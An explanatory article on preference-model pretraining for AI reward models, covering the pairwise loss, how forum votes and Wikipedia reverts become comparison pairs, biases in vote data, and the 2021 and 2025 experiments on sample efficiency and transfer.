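# Preference-model pretraining on large comparison corpora before fine-tuning on human feedback

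## What preference models are and why a stage was added to their training

Preference-model pretraining is an extra stage in the training of preference models, which developers use to shape the behaviour of AI assistants. A preference model takes in a piece of text, usually a question with one response, and outputs a single number. Developers train it on human judgements so that, of two responses to the same question, the one people prefer gets the higher number. These judgements are slow and expensive to collect. In December 2021, a group at the AI company Anthropic proposed a method that needed fewer of them. The model would train first on millions of comparisons drawn from existing votes and edits on public websites, and only then on a small set of judgements collected for the purpose.

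### One score at the end of the text

Developers build a preference model from a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) over an enormous body of text. At every token, the network computes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and its last layer turns the list into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace that layer with one that turns the list into a single score, which they read at the final token, once the network has processed the whole text. They keep the rest of the network, so the preference model starts with what the language model learned about grammar, facts and tone.

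*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a large study from Alibaba and Fudan University, describes this as the typical design, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes essentially the same design as the most common. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards the outputs at earlier tokens in both training and use.

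The network's score is read only once per text, so it matters that the network can tell where the text ends. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a December 2021 paper from Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues added a special end marker to each text and read the score there, which made their models more accurate. They guessed that this helped because one or two closing words can reverse the meaning of a passage. Without the marker, the network also has to produce a sensible score at every token where the text might end.

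### The pairwise loss

The training data are comparison pairs: two texts for the same context, one of which carries the label "better". The model scores both. Its predicted probability that a person prefers the better text is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(score of worse − score of better)),

a formula that goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Training lowers the pairwise loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability:

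loss = −log P = log(1 + exp(score of worse − score of better)).

If the better response scores 1.2 and the worse one 0.2, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or 73%. The loss is the natural logarithm of 1.37, about 0.31. If both responses get the same score, as they do from a model that cannot distinguish them, P is 50% and the loss is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

| Score of better text | Score of worse text | Predicted preference for the better text | Loss | Push on the gap |
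|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The last column is the size of the slope of the loss with respect to the gap, which equals 1 − P. It shows how strongly a pair affects the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) during training. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect, and pairs that it ranks in the wrong order have the most.

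The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. The gap is meaningful if the model is well calibrated, so that people choose the higher-scored response 73% of the time when the gap is 1, for example. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested calibration on comparisons held out of training in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a follow-up from Anthropic. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident. The paper also converts the gap to Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a score gap of 1 equals about 174 points.

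Researchers usually report accuracy alongside the loss. Accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the better text the higher score, so random guessing gets 50%. A model is unlikely to reach 100% on human labels because the labels are opinions. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

### Filter and reward

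The simplest use of a preference model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Bai and colleagues used this method while collecting data, most often with 16 candidates per response. Best-of-N sampling requires no further training of the language model, but the model has to generate N times as much text for each answer.

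Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error so that its outputs earn a higher numerical reward, makes heavier use of the scores. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers use the preference model's score as the reward and call the model a reward model in that role. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why it helps to learn the reward before training the assistant. Developers can train the reward model with ordinary supervised methods and test it in isolation. It can then score new outputs that no human has labelled, so developers need fewer human judgements.

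Errors in the reward model spread to the assistant. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and then trained an assistant using one of the two as the reward. The two models gave similar average scores up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used as the reward gave higher average scores than the other, so part of the apparent progress came from quirks of that one model. Preference models also make plain mistakes. On a test question about how US presidential elections work, Anthropic's models strongly favoured a fluent answer with wrong electoral-vote figures over an admission of ignorance.

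A developer could skip the scoring and train the language model to imitate good responses instead. Askell and colleagues found that preference models did far better than imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarizing an article, but about the same on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as writing a Python function that must pass tests. They expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the preference model behind it, so they had reason to look for more efficient ways to improve preference models.

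### Scarce labels and plentiful votes

The natural way to get comparison pairs is to show people two outputs of a model and ask which is better. Askell and colleagues noted that good judgements may be expensive, and saw a hint that they would become harder to get as models improved. When crowdworkers compared models of different sizes, the ratings rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues attributed the plateau to the workers' training and incentives, not to the two largest models being equally capable. The instructions were simple, and the workers had a reason to finish quickly.

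In their first round, Bai and colleagues collected 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 from red-teaming, in which workers try to provoke harmful answers. Two later rounds brought the total to about 162,000, a large set for its day. The fine-tuning sets in the 2021 experiments ranged from thousands to tens of thousands of pairs.

Comparison corpora built from the web contain millions of pairs, on the order of a hundred times as many as the human-feedback sets used for fine-tuning. Two answers to the same question on a question-and-answer site form a pair whenever their vote totals differ, and a Wikipedia edit that undoes vandalism provides a worse and a better version of the same passage. The people who cast those votes and made those edits were not trying to train a preference model, and what they rewarded is only loosely related to what an assistant's developer wants.

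Askell and colleagues therefore placed a new stage between the two that already existed. The amounts below are those of their experiments.

| Step | Training data | Amount | What the training optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model pretraining | Web pages, books, code and other text | 400 billion tokens | Prediction of the next token |
| Preference-model pretraining | Comparisons from public websites | Millions of pairs | Pairwise loss, plus next-token prediction on the better text |
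| Preference fine-tuning | Comparisons for the target task | Thousands to tens of thousands of pairs | Pairwise loss, plus next-token prediction on the better text |

Each step continues from the network that the previous one produced, with smaller updates. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was a tenth of its original value in the new stage and a hundredth in preference fine-tuning. The benefit of the new stage depended on its next-token term. With the pairwise loss alone, models were typically worse after fine-tuning than models trained without the extra stage.

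### Fewer labels, higher accuracy, or both

Askell and colleagues were counting on transfer, the effect that training on one kind of comparison has on performance on another. A model that has learned to separate popular from unpopular answers about cooking or Python may need fewer examples to learn to separate good summaries from bad ones. Transfer can also be negative. In a test with artificial data, they found that a model that first learned a very different ordering did worse in fine-tuning than a model with no pretraining on comparisons.

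"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" claims two benefits for the stage. The main one is sample efficiency, meaning that a model needs fewer fine-tuning pairs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose a model without the stage reaches 70% accuracy after 5,000 pairs, and a model with it gets there after 500. The stage has saved 4,500 labels, even if both models eventually level off at 75%. The paper also reports that the stage "often improves the asymptotic performance", which is the accuracy a model settles at when further labels no longer help.

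Evidence that preference-model pretraining raises final accuracy is harder to get than evidence that it saves labels. Askell and colleagues tested the saving directly by comparing models with and without it after 500 and 5,000 pairs. They found clear gains for their larger models, though the gains were smaller at 5,000 pairs. This would be expected if the two learning curves were converging, but it doesn't prove that they meet. Showing a higher plateau requires fine-tuning on enough pairs for both curves to flatten, and with tens of thousands of pairs at most, it is hard to be sure that they have.

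If the pretraining stage only saves labels, it loses its value once a developer has plenty of them from people or machines, whereas a gain in final accuracy would make it worth running however many labels there are. In 2025, Wang and colleagues credited the 2021 work with better sample efficiency and with transfer to different fine-tuning sets, but did not list higher final accuracy among its findings.

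### A different method with a similar name

Preference-model pretraining is easy to confuse with pretraining the language model itself on preference signals. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) studied the second approach in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained a randomly initialized network on 3.3 billion tokens of text or code, while an automatic scorer rated each sentence or line. For offensive language the scorer was an existing toxicity classifier, and for code it was a program that checks Python formatting rules. In conditional training, the variant that worked best, a "good" or "bad" marker precedes each segment, depending on whether its score clears a threshold. The network learns to predict both kinds of text, and the developer begins the prompt with the "good" marker to generate output. The average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0011 with conditional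 training, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

That method produces a model that generates text, whereas preference-model pretraining produces a model that scores it. Korbak and colleagues also used no comparison pairs, because their scorers rate one segment at a time, and they needed a working scorer before they could start. A preference model could in principle be that scorer, so a developer might use both methods in one pipeline. The 2021 experiments on preference models also attached the labels GOOD and BAD to texts, but did so to construct pairs for the scoring model.

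Work on conditional training continues separately. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the two markers with 844 features of meaning, which a dedicated encoder feeds to a 3-billion-parameter language model throughout its pretraining. They used no comparison pairs or preference model.

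## How votes and edits on the web become comparison pairs

A public forum supplies texts and vote totals but no comparison pairs, so whoever builds the corpus has to choose two texts that share a context and decide how large a gap in votes counts as a preference. Askell and colleagues give their rules in an appendix to the 2021 paper. Wang and colleagues used simpler rules in 2025 and also measured which forum's pairs were most useful.

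### The 2021 corpora

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Askell and colleagues took the public dump of the network and gave every answer a score:

score = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer.

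An answer with a negative total gets −1, so "upvotes" here must mean upvotes minus downvotes. For each question, they sampled two answers with different scores, labelled the higher-scoring one as better, and skipped the question if no such pair existed.

Suppose a question has an accepted answer with 31 upvotes and another answer with 6. The first scores 6, which is log2(32) = 5 plus 1 for acceptance. The second scores log2(7), about 2.8, which rounds to 3. The scores differ, so the answers form a pair. Two unaccepted answers with 30 and 33 upvotes come to 4.95 and 5.09, which both round to 5, so they don't form a pair.

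| Upvotes | Score | Score if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2–4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5–10 | 3 | 4 |
| 11–21 | 4 | 5 |
| 22–44 | 5 | 6 |
| 45–89 | 6 | 7 |

Because of the logarithm, each extra point takes about twice as many votes as the last. This makes sense for a popular question, where a gap of three votes between two answers with about 30 votes each is probably noise. Rounding produces some odd results, since answers with 21 and 22 upvotes make a pair while answers with 22 and 44 do not. At the bottom of the scale, a single vote is enough to separate two answers.

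The Reddit corpus came from the Pushshift archive of posts and comments. For each post, Askell and colleagues sampled two comment threads that were identical except for the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They didn't apply a logarithm or rounding to the votes, so any difference counted. They removed deleted comments and comments by bots, and kept only about fifty subreddits (Reddit's topic communities) that they believed had the best data, including askscience, AskHistorians, Showerthoughts and malefashionadvice. They left out AmItheAsshole, where users judge each other's conduct, because it overlaps with a dataset of moral judgements that they later used for fine-tuning.

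Wikipedia has no votes, but it keeps the full history of every page, and editors often attach a short explanation to a change. Askell and colleagues looked for edits that reverted "suspected vandalism", such as misleading or irrelevant insertions. They paired the text before each revert with the text after it, and labeled the later version as better. To keep the texts short, they used only the sections that the edit changed, with one pair per section. They also removed hyperlinks, citations and tables.

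All three corpora use a plain text layout. A Stack Exchange item consists of the question and one answer, each after a label. A Reddit item has the post and then the comments in order, each with its author's alias. A Wikipedia item has the page title, the section title and the section's text. The model read at most 1,024 tokens of each item. The Reddit layout leaves out the subreddit's name, so the model has to infer from the text whether a comment comes from, say, a history forum or a joke forum. Because the layout includes aliases, a model could in principle learn that comments by certain frequent posters tend to be preferred.

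| Source | Signal for "better" | Training pairs | Test pairs | Share of training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Higher rounded score | 5.8 million | 59,000 | 70% |
| Reddit | More upvotes on the last comment | 1.1 million | 11,000 | 13% |
| Wikipedia | Version after the revert | 1.4 million | 14,000 | 17% |

Askell and colleagues also trained on all three corpora combined, which they called the Mix. It holds 8.3 million pairs. They went through each corpus exactly once without reweighting, so 5.8 million of the pairs, or about 70%, come from Stack Exchange, and results for the Mix mostly reflect that corpus. Before training, they binarized the pairs by relabelling them with GOOD and BAD, which doubles every count but doesn't change the proportions.

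### Net votes and margins in the 2025 recipe

Wang and colleagues collected posts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. For each post, they sampled two responses with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and labelled the one with the higher total as better. On Stack Exchange, they counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote.

The two recipes can put opposite labels on the same pair. Suppose an accepted answer has 30 upvotes and an unaccepted one has 44. Under the 2021 formula, the accepted answer is labeled better, with a score of 6 against 5. Under the 2025 recipe, it is labeled worse, with a total of 31 against 44. Askell and colleagues in effect counted acceptance as a doubling of the votes, while Wang and colleagues counted it as one extra vote. Neither paper compares the two weightings. The choice matters less for answers with few votes.

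Wang and colleagues found long-tailed distributions in the Stack Exchange data they had collected. Most posts had a single reply, most replies had fewer than 10 upvotes, and many had none. A post needs at least two replies with different vote totals to produce a pair, so they discarded a significant portion of the data, but they still got about 15 million pairs. They also found a weak positive correlation between a reply's length and its votes, and suggested that length reflects the effort its author put in.

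If so many answers have only a few votes, many pairs must reflect the opinions of two or three people. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether pairs with close vote totals make worse training data. They grouped pairs by the difference in votes, trained a separate model on each group, and measured accuracy on five outside benchmarks, which the next subsection describes.

| Benchmark | Margin of 1–2 votes | 3–5 votes | 6–10 votes | 11 or more |
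|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 63.1 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| PPE-Objective | 59.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| RMB | 73.8 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 79.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| RM-Bench | 75.2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 71.1 |

They concluded that the margin makes no significant difference. That fairly describes the two PPE benchmarks, but it's too strong for RewardBench, where the model trained on the closest votes is 4 to 6 points behind the rest. On RM-Bench the order reverses, and the closest votes give the best model by up to 4 points. So the margin does seem to matter for some tests, but no single threshold would help on all of them. A developer who dropped the close votes would lose a lot of data and might gain nothing overall.

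### Stack Exchange against Reddit and Quora

To compare the forums as sources, Wang and colleagues took 800,000 pairs from each and trained the same model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on each set. None of the models had any fine-tuning on other preference data before the test. The benchmarks consist of pairs of responses, mostly by AI models, with a known better one:

- PPE-Human uses the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models.
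- PPE-Objective averages five sets of questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and programming.
- RMB has labels from the model GPT-4, with some human verification.
- RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, and includes flawed responses written to mislead the preference model.
- RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. In its chat part, the worse response contains an inserted factual error.

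| Benchmark | Stack Exchange | Its mathematics board only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM, for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The model trained on Stack Exchange scored highest of the forum models on all five benchmarks. It led the next forum by under 3 points on the two PPE benchmarks and by 7 to 12 points on the others. Although its only preference training data came from users' votes on each other's answers, it also beat ArmoRM, an openly available 8-billion-parameter preference model, on PPE-Human and RMB. It trailed ArmoRM on the other three.

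More surprisingly, a model trained only on the mathematics board did nearly as well on general chat and safety as one trained on the whole network, and 2.5 points better on RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues then trained models on Stack Overflow alone and on the 170 or so smaller boards together. On each benchmark, the models trained on different boards scored within 3 points of one another. Oversampling the rarer programming topics on Stack Overflow, to make the data more diverse, changed the scores little. They took this as evidence that human preferences don't depend much on the subject. Another possible explanation is that the boards share a style, with answers that address the question and show their working, and that each model learned this style from whichever boards it was trained on.

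In a second test, Wang and colleagues trained one model on each of the three forums and a fourth on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators. Each model then had to predict the labels of the other three sources. The Stack Exchange model generalised best of the three forum models. A source can do well on public benchmarks just because its conventions happen to match theirs, but this test doesn't depend on those benchmarks. They then built their full corpus from Stack Exchange alone.

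The comparison controls for the number of pairs and for the model, but not for how carefully each forum was filtered. Wang and colleagues don't describe a whitelist of subreddits like the one from 2021, so their Reddit pairs may include communities that Askell and colleagues would have left out. They suspected that Stack Exchange has so few very short answers because its moderation removes replies without much content. Selecting subreddits more carefully might close some of the gap, but it seems unlikely to close all 17 points on RMB.

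### Herding, position and time

Using votes as labels assumes that readers preferred the text with more votes. But forum readers see answers under unequal conditions rather than side by side. One answer was posted first and appears higher on the page, and newcomers can see from its vote count what others thought.

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) measured how a comment's score affects later votes, using a randomized experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to start with an artificial vote of +1, an artificial vote of −1, or no artificial vote (the control group). Random assignment was essential because a highly rated comment may simply be good, in which case later upvotes aren't evidence of influence, as Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*.

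A single false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. False downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from readers who apparently wanted to correct them. A later article, *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, reports that the net effect was slightly positive and not statistically significant. Taylor adds that the artificial votes drew more people into voting, but that he and his co-authors found little sign that they drew a different kind of person, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

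If an early vote lifts one of two equally good answers by 25%, from 20 upvotes to 25, the 2021 formula scores them 4 and 5, and the accidental difference becomes a training pair. With 25 and 31 upvotes, both would score 5 and form no pair. A 25% rise moves log2 by about 0.3, so rounding should remove roughly two in three of these accidental differences. The 2025 recipe has no rounding and would turn every one of them into a pair. These errors point in random directions, though, and a model that trains on millions of pairs can average out much of their effect.

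MIT News reported that herding also varied by subject, appearing in stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about IT, economics, "fun" or general news. This is mildly reassuring about Stack Overflow, which covers programming. But the finding comes from a different site with different voting habits, and Duncan Watts, a social influence researcher who was not involved in the study, asked whether the tilt towards positive votes was particular to that site.

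Position on the page is a bigger worry, because it doesn't average out as easily. In an experiment with a question-answering system, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, found a strong bias towards answers that come earlier in the list, which grew with the mental effort the task demanded. *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* reports that a story at the top of a list of news stories gets about five times as much attention as one lower down. If votes rise in proportion to attention, a fivefold difference adds more than two points on the 2021 scale, where the asker's acceptance adds one, and rounding can't remove a gap that large.

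Position and herding also reinforce each other, since many platforms sort content by the votes it has already received. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) describes another bias, from reputation, on Stack Exchange. The site shows the answerer's reputation score and badges beside each answer, so readers may vote for the author as much as for the text. Unlike an accidental early vote, reputation could consistently push labels towards the style of established users. It is debatable whether that is a defect, since established users may also write better answers.

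### A filter on posting time

Posting time is easier to deal with, because forums record it. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or SHP, is a set of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits, and its rule exploits the head start that early comments enjoy. A pair enters the dataset only if the comment with the higher score was written later. Suppose one comment went up at nine o'clock and has 40 points, and another went up at eleven and has 55. The later comment had less time to collect votes and still won, so readers presumably preferred it. If the nine o'clock comment had the 55 points, its lead might come from exposure alone, and SHP leaves the pair out. (One of the numbered rules in the dataset's documentation gives the time order backwards, but the introduction and the definitions of the data fields both agree with the version given here.)

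The dataset also requires each post to have a score of at least 10 and each comment a score of at least 2, so at least one reader voted for the comment. It excludes comments by moderators and by the post's author, and takes at most 50 comments from each post. The posts come from subreddits where people ask questions and value helpful answers, such as askculinary and legaladvice. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, covers both Reddit and Stack Exchange and has 1 to 10 million examples.

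Neither Askell and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues describe a check on posting time. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), a Meta and University of Washington study of how votes work in 45 subreddits, provides some evidence that posting time matters. An ordinary preference model based on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, given only the post and the comments, predicted which comment had more net votes 80.9% of the time. An earlier method that also uses timing information reached 83.7%. The 2.8-point difference is modest, but it shows that votes partly reflect timing, which is not useful for a preference model to learn.

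The time filter does not correct for herding, because once the later comment is ahead, its high score attracts more votes. SHP's documentation acknowledges this, citing the 2013 experiment, and notes that the label is not what it would be if every reader voted independently. It adds that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no source, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from rich, English-speaking countries.

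In *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting*, Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) tried to correct votes after the fact. They fitted a model that accounts for an answer's position and the votes visible when each new vote came in, then estimated each answer's quality. Rankings based on these estimates agreed better with users' expressed sentiment and with GPT-4o's quality ratings than rankings by raw votes did. A developer could relabel comparison pairs this way, but would need to know the order in which votes arrived. The agreement with GPT-4o is also only as informative as GPT-4o's ratings are reliable.

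Wikipedia reverts avoid most of these problems because one editor decides that a passage is vandalised, and the label doesn't depend on how many people saw it. But the pairs only show how a sound paragraph differs from a vandalised one, not which of two sound paragraphs is better.

### Communities with different tastes

Even a fair vote would reflect the taste of a particular community. Li and colleagues trained their model to weigh 19 attributes of a comment, such as humour, politeness and respect for tradition, then found which mattered most in each subreddit. In AskHistorians, where moderators expect long, well-researched answers, verbosity mattered most, and directness mattered less than in any other community. In MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories of obeying stupid orders exactly, sarcasm and directness mattered most. Hedonism ranked high in femalefashionadvice.

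The attribute weights come from inside a model, so they are only indirect evidence of what readers value. Li and colleagues checked them against human judgements. The correlation between verbosity and preference was 0.12 in AskHistorians and −0.06 in HighQualityGifs. The signs match those of the weights, but both correlations are small.

Other results from the same study also suggest that votes follow local rules. GPT-4o, which had no training on these communities, picked the comment with more votes only 57.9% of the time on average. The ordinary preference model, trained on each community's votes, was right 89.0% of the time in AskHistorians and 63.2% in NoStupidQuestions. Its average accuracy fell from 80.9% on comments from 2022, the year of its training data, to 56.2% on comments from January 2023. Such a large drop within about a month of the training period suggests that much of what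 the model had learned was not a durable standard of quality. With information about timing, accuracy fell only to 68.0%.

The same problem appears in SHP. A model trained on all 18 subreddits reached 72 to 73% accuracy, but SHP warns that a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one, such as when it moves from cooking questions to car questions. Training only on pairs where one comment had at least twice the other's score, with at most five pairs per post, raised accuracy on most test pairs. This seems to contradict what Wang and colleagues found about vote margins. However, SHP's test pairs came from the same subreddits as its training pairs, where wider vote margins give a clearer signal of local taste, while Wang and colleagues tested on benchmarks unrelated to the forum.

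The same distinction helps with the larger disagreement over whether preferences carry across subjects. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model trained on Stack Exchange votes could recognise a good answer from an AI assistant, and found that almost any part of the site worked as training data. They did not test whether a model trained on the mathematics board could predict votes on the cooking board. Reddit's communities differ in purpose as well as subject, and some exist to be funny or cruel. A corpus that pools them contains some pairs in which the sarcastic reply wins and others in which the patient one does. If the text omits the subreddit's name, the model has to fit both preferences without that cue.

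## The controlled experiments of 2021 on sample efficiency and transfer

Forum votes reflect local taste, herding and how early something was posted, so pretraining on millions of them might give a model little advantage in judging summaries. It might even teach the model patterns that fine-tuning then has to undo. Askell and colleagues tested this by taking the same language models, putting some of them through preference-model pretraining, fine-tuning all of them on the same tasks, and comparing their accuracy on unseen pairs.

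### Seven tasks, with and without the stage

The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In runs with preference-model pretraining, a model trained for one pass over one of the four corpora (Stack Exchange, Reddit, Wikipedia or the Mix) before fine-tuning. The control went straight from language-model pretraining to fine-tuning. Each run produces a learning curve, which plots task accuracy against the number of fine-tuning pairs. If preference-model pretraining helps, the curve for runs that include it lies above the control's.

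Preference-model pretraining takes little compute compared with the language-model pretraining before it. The Mix holds 8.3 million pairs, binarizing turns each pair into four labelled texts, and the model processes up to 1,024 tokens of each. That makes at most 34 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the 400 billion the language model had already processed.

The target tasks were a summarization dataset from OpenAI, a test of everyday common sense, and the five parts of a benchmark called Ethics.

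| Task | Judgement it tests | Source of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to Summarize | Which of two summaries of a Reddit post a person preferred | Mostly language models |
| HellaSwag | Which ending correctly continues a description of an everyday situation | Right endings from people, wrong ones from a model |
| Ethics: justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently is reasonable | People |
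| Ethics: deontology | Whether an excuse or a claimed duty is reasonable | People |
| Ethics: virtue | Whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour | People |
| Ethics: utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | People |
| Ethics: commonsense morality | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | People |

Only Learn to Summarize resembles the task of a preference model used to train an assistant. Its labels record which of two texts a person preferred, and models wrote most of the texts. Every HellaSwag item has a correct answer, and its labels don't record anyone's preference. The Ethics datasets involve human judgements of conduct rather than of response quality.

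### Gains at 500 and 5,000 pairs

Preference-model pretraining helped most when fine-tuning data was scarce, below about 10,000 pairs. Askell and colleagues summarised the results for models trained on the Mix at 500 and 5,000 fine-tuning pairs. At 500 pairs, the stage clearly improved accuracy for models above roughly 1 billion parameters but had no visible benefit for smaller ones. At 5,000 pairs, the larger models still gained, but less. The advantage also tended to grow with model size.

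These results appear as curves, with no table of accuracies, so values like 10,000 pairs and 1 billion parameters are estimates read from plots. The parameter figure is especially rough because the tested model sizes are several times apart (the largest has four times as many parameters as the next largest), and the true threshold could be anywhere between two tested sizes.

The pretraining stage can save more labels at 5,000 pairs than at 500, even if it adds less accuracy there. Bai and colleagues found that preference-model accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, so each doubling of the data adds about the same number of points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doubling adds 2 points. If the stage adds 4 points at 500 pairs, the control would need two doublings, to 2,000 pairs, to catch up. If it adds only 2 points at 5,000 pairs, the control would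 need one doubling, to 10,000. The stage saves 1,500 labels in the first case and 5,000 in the second, and the same arithmetic applies to any curve of this shape. The smaller gain at 5,000 pairs could therefore be more valuable to someone who pays by the label.

The gain appeared only above a certain model size, which suggests that pretraining does more than train the new output layer. That layer starts with no useful values, and 500 pairs provide little data to set them, so comparisons of any kind might help. But small models also start with a new output layer, and they showed no visible gain. The benefit therefore seems to come from something only the larger networks could learn from the votes, presumably features of a good answer that also hold outside the forum.

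Small models may lack the capacity, or they may learn the forum's surface patterns, which are easier to fit and less useful elsewhere. A 2025 result fits the second explanation. Wang and colleagues trained models of several sizes on Stack Exchange votes, and the larger ones relied less on answer length and formatting.

### Gains by corpus and by task

Askell and colleagues found that pretraining on each corpus transferred to a variety of tasks, even tasks with no obvious similarity to the corpus. This is especially surprising for Wikipedia, because a model that has learned to tell a sound paragraph from a vandalised one doesn't seem well prepared to judge whether someone's excuse is reasonable.

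It is hard to tell from these runs which corpus is best, though. A model trained on Stack Exchange saw about five times as many pairs as one trained on Reddit, so any advantage could come from quantity, quality or both. The 2025 comparison of forums is better evidence about quality because it used equal numbers of pairs.

The curves at 500 and 5,000 pairs are averages over seven tasks, five of them from Ethics, so moral judgement accounts for 71% of the average and Learn to Summarize for 14%. A pretraining stage that helped a great deal with Ethics but not at all with summaries would still raise the average substantially. The finding that transfer was broad makes this extreme case unlikely, but someone training an assistant should care mainly about Learn to Summarize, the one task of the seven that resembles theirs.

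### The language-modelling term

The gains depended on training the models on a next-token loss as well as the pairwise loss. The next-token loss supplies far more information. Given two texts of a thousand tokens each, the pairwise loss uses only the fact that one should score higher than the other, while the next-token loss evaluates about a thousand predictions on the better text alone.

Askell and colleagues removed the next-token term from the preference-model pretraining loss to test whether it mattered. Pretraining with the pairwise loss alone still helped when there were very few fine-tuning pairs. As the number of pairs grew, those models fell behind the control, which had not been pretrained on forum votes.

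They conjectured that the pairwise loss on its own leads the network towards shortcuts, such as the length of a text or the frequency of certain tokens. If the better answer were the longer one in 60% of the pairs, a network that only measured length would get 60% accuracy without understanding the content. Binarizing the pairs doesn't remove this shortcut. The two texts in a binarized pair have the same length, but the network can learn that GOOD goes with long texts and BAD with short ones.

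The conjecture could also explain the crossover. Training on the pairwise loss alone would push the network towards shallow features and erode what it learned in language-model pretraining. The resulting crude sense of what people like would still help when there are only a few hundred pairs, but with several thousand, the control could overtake because its knowledge of language is intact. The next-token term would prevent the damage, because a network that starts to lose its grammar immediately gets a higher loss on the better text. Askell and colleagues didn't test this mechanism directly, and the result fits other explanations too. For example, the next-token term might help simply because it adds language-model training on well-written answers.

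The 2025 study gives good evidence for part of the conjecture. Wang and colleagues split their validation pairs into those where the better answer was longer and those where it was shorter. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the first group and only 57% of the second. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. The model's choices also correlated more strongly with length than the human votes did, so the model was exaggerating a real tendency in the data. Both more training and larger models weakened the correlation.

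This shows that a preference model takes the length shortcut first. But Wang and colleagues trained on the pairwise loss alone, with no next-token term, and their version of the pretraining stage improved fine-tuning with 7,000 pairs and even with 100,000. That result is hard to reconcile with the 2021 ablation.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the 2025 gains appear in a 7-billion-parameter model, well below the largest one from 2021. The amount of data may matter, since a model has more time to get past the shortcut with 15 million pairs than with 5.8 million. The tests also differed. In 2021 the test pairs came from the same source as the fine-tuning pairs, so a control model could catch up by seeing more of them. The 2025 tests were outside benchmarks, which put a model that has seen only its fine-tuning set at a disadvantage. Broad exposure to votes could help there,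 even if the model loses some knowledge of language. Repeating the 2025 runs with the next-token term added would help separate these possibilities. Until then, it is safest to conclude that the term was necessary in the 2021 recipe and may not be in others.

### End marker, learning rates and ensembles

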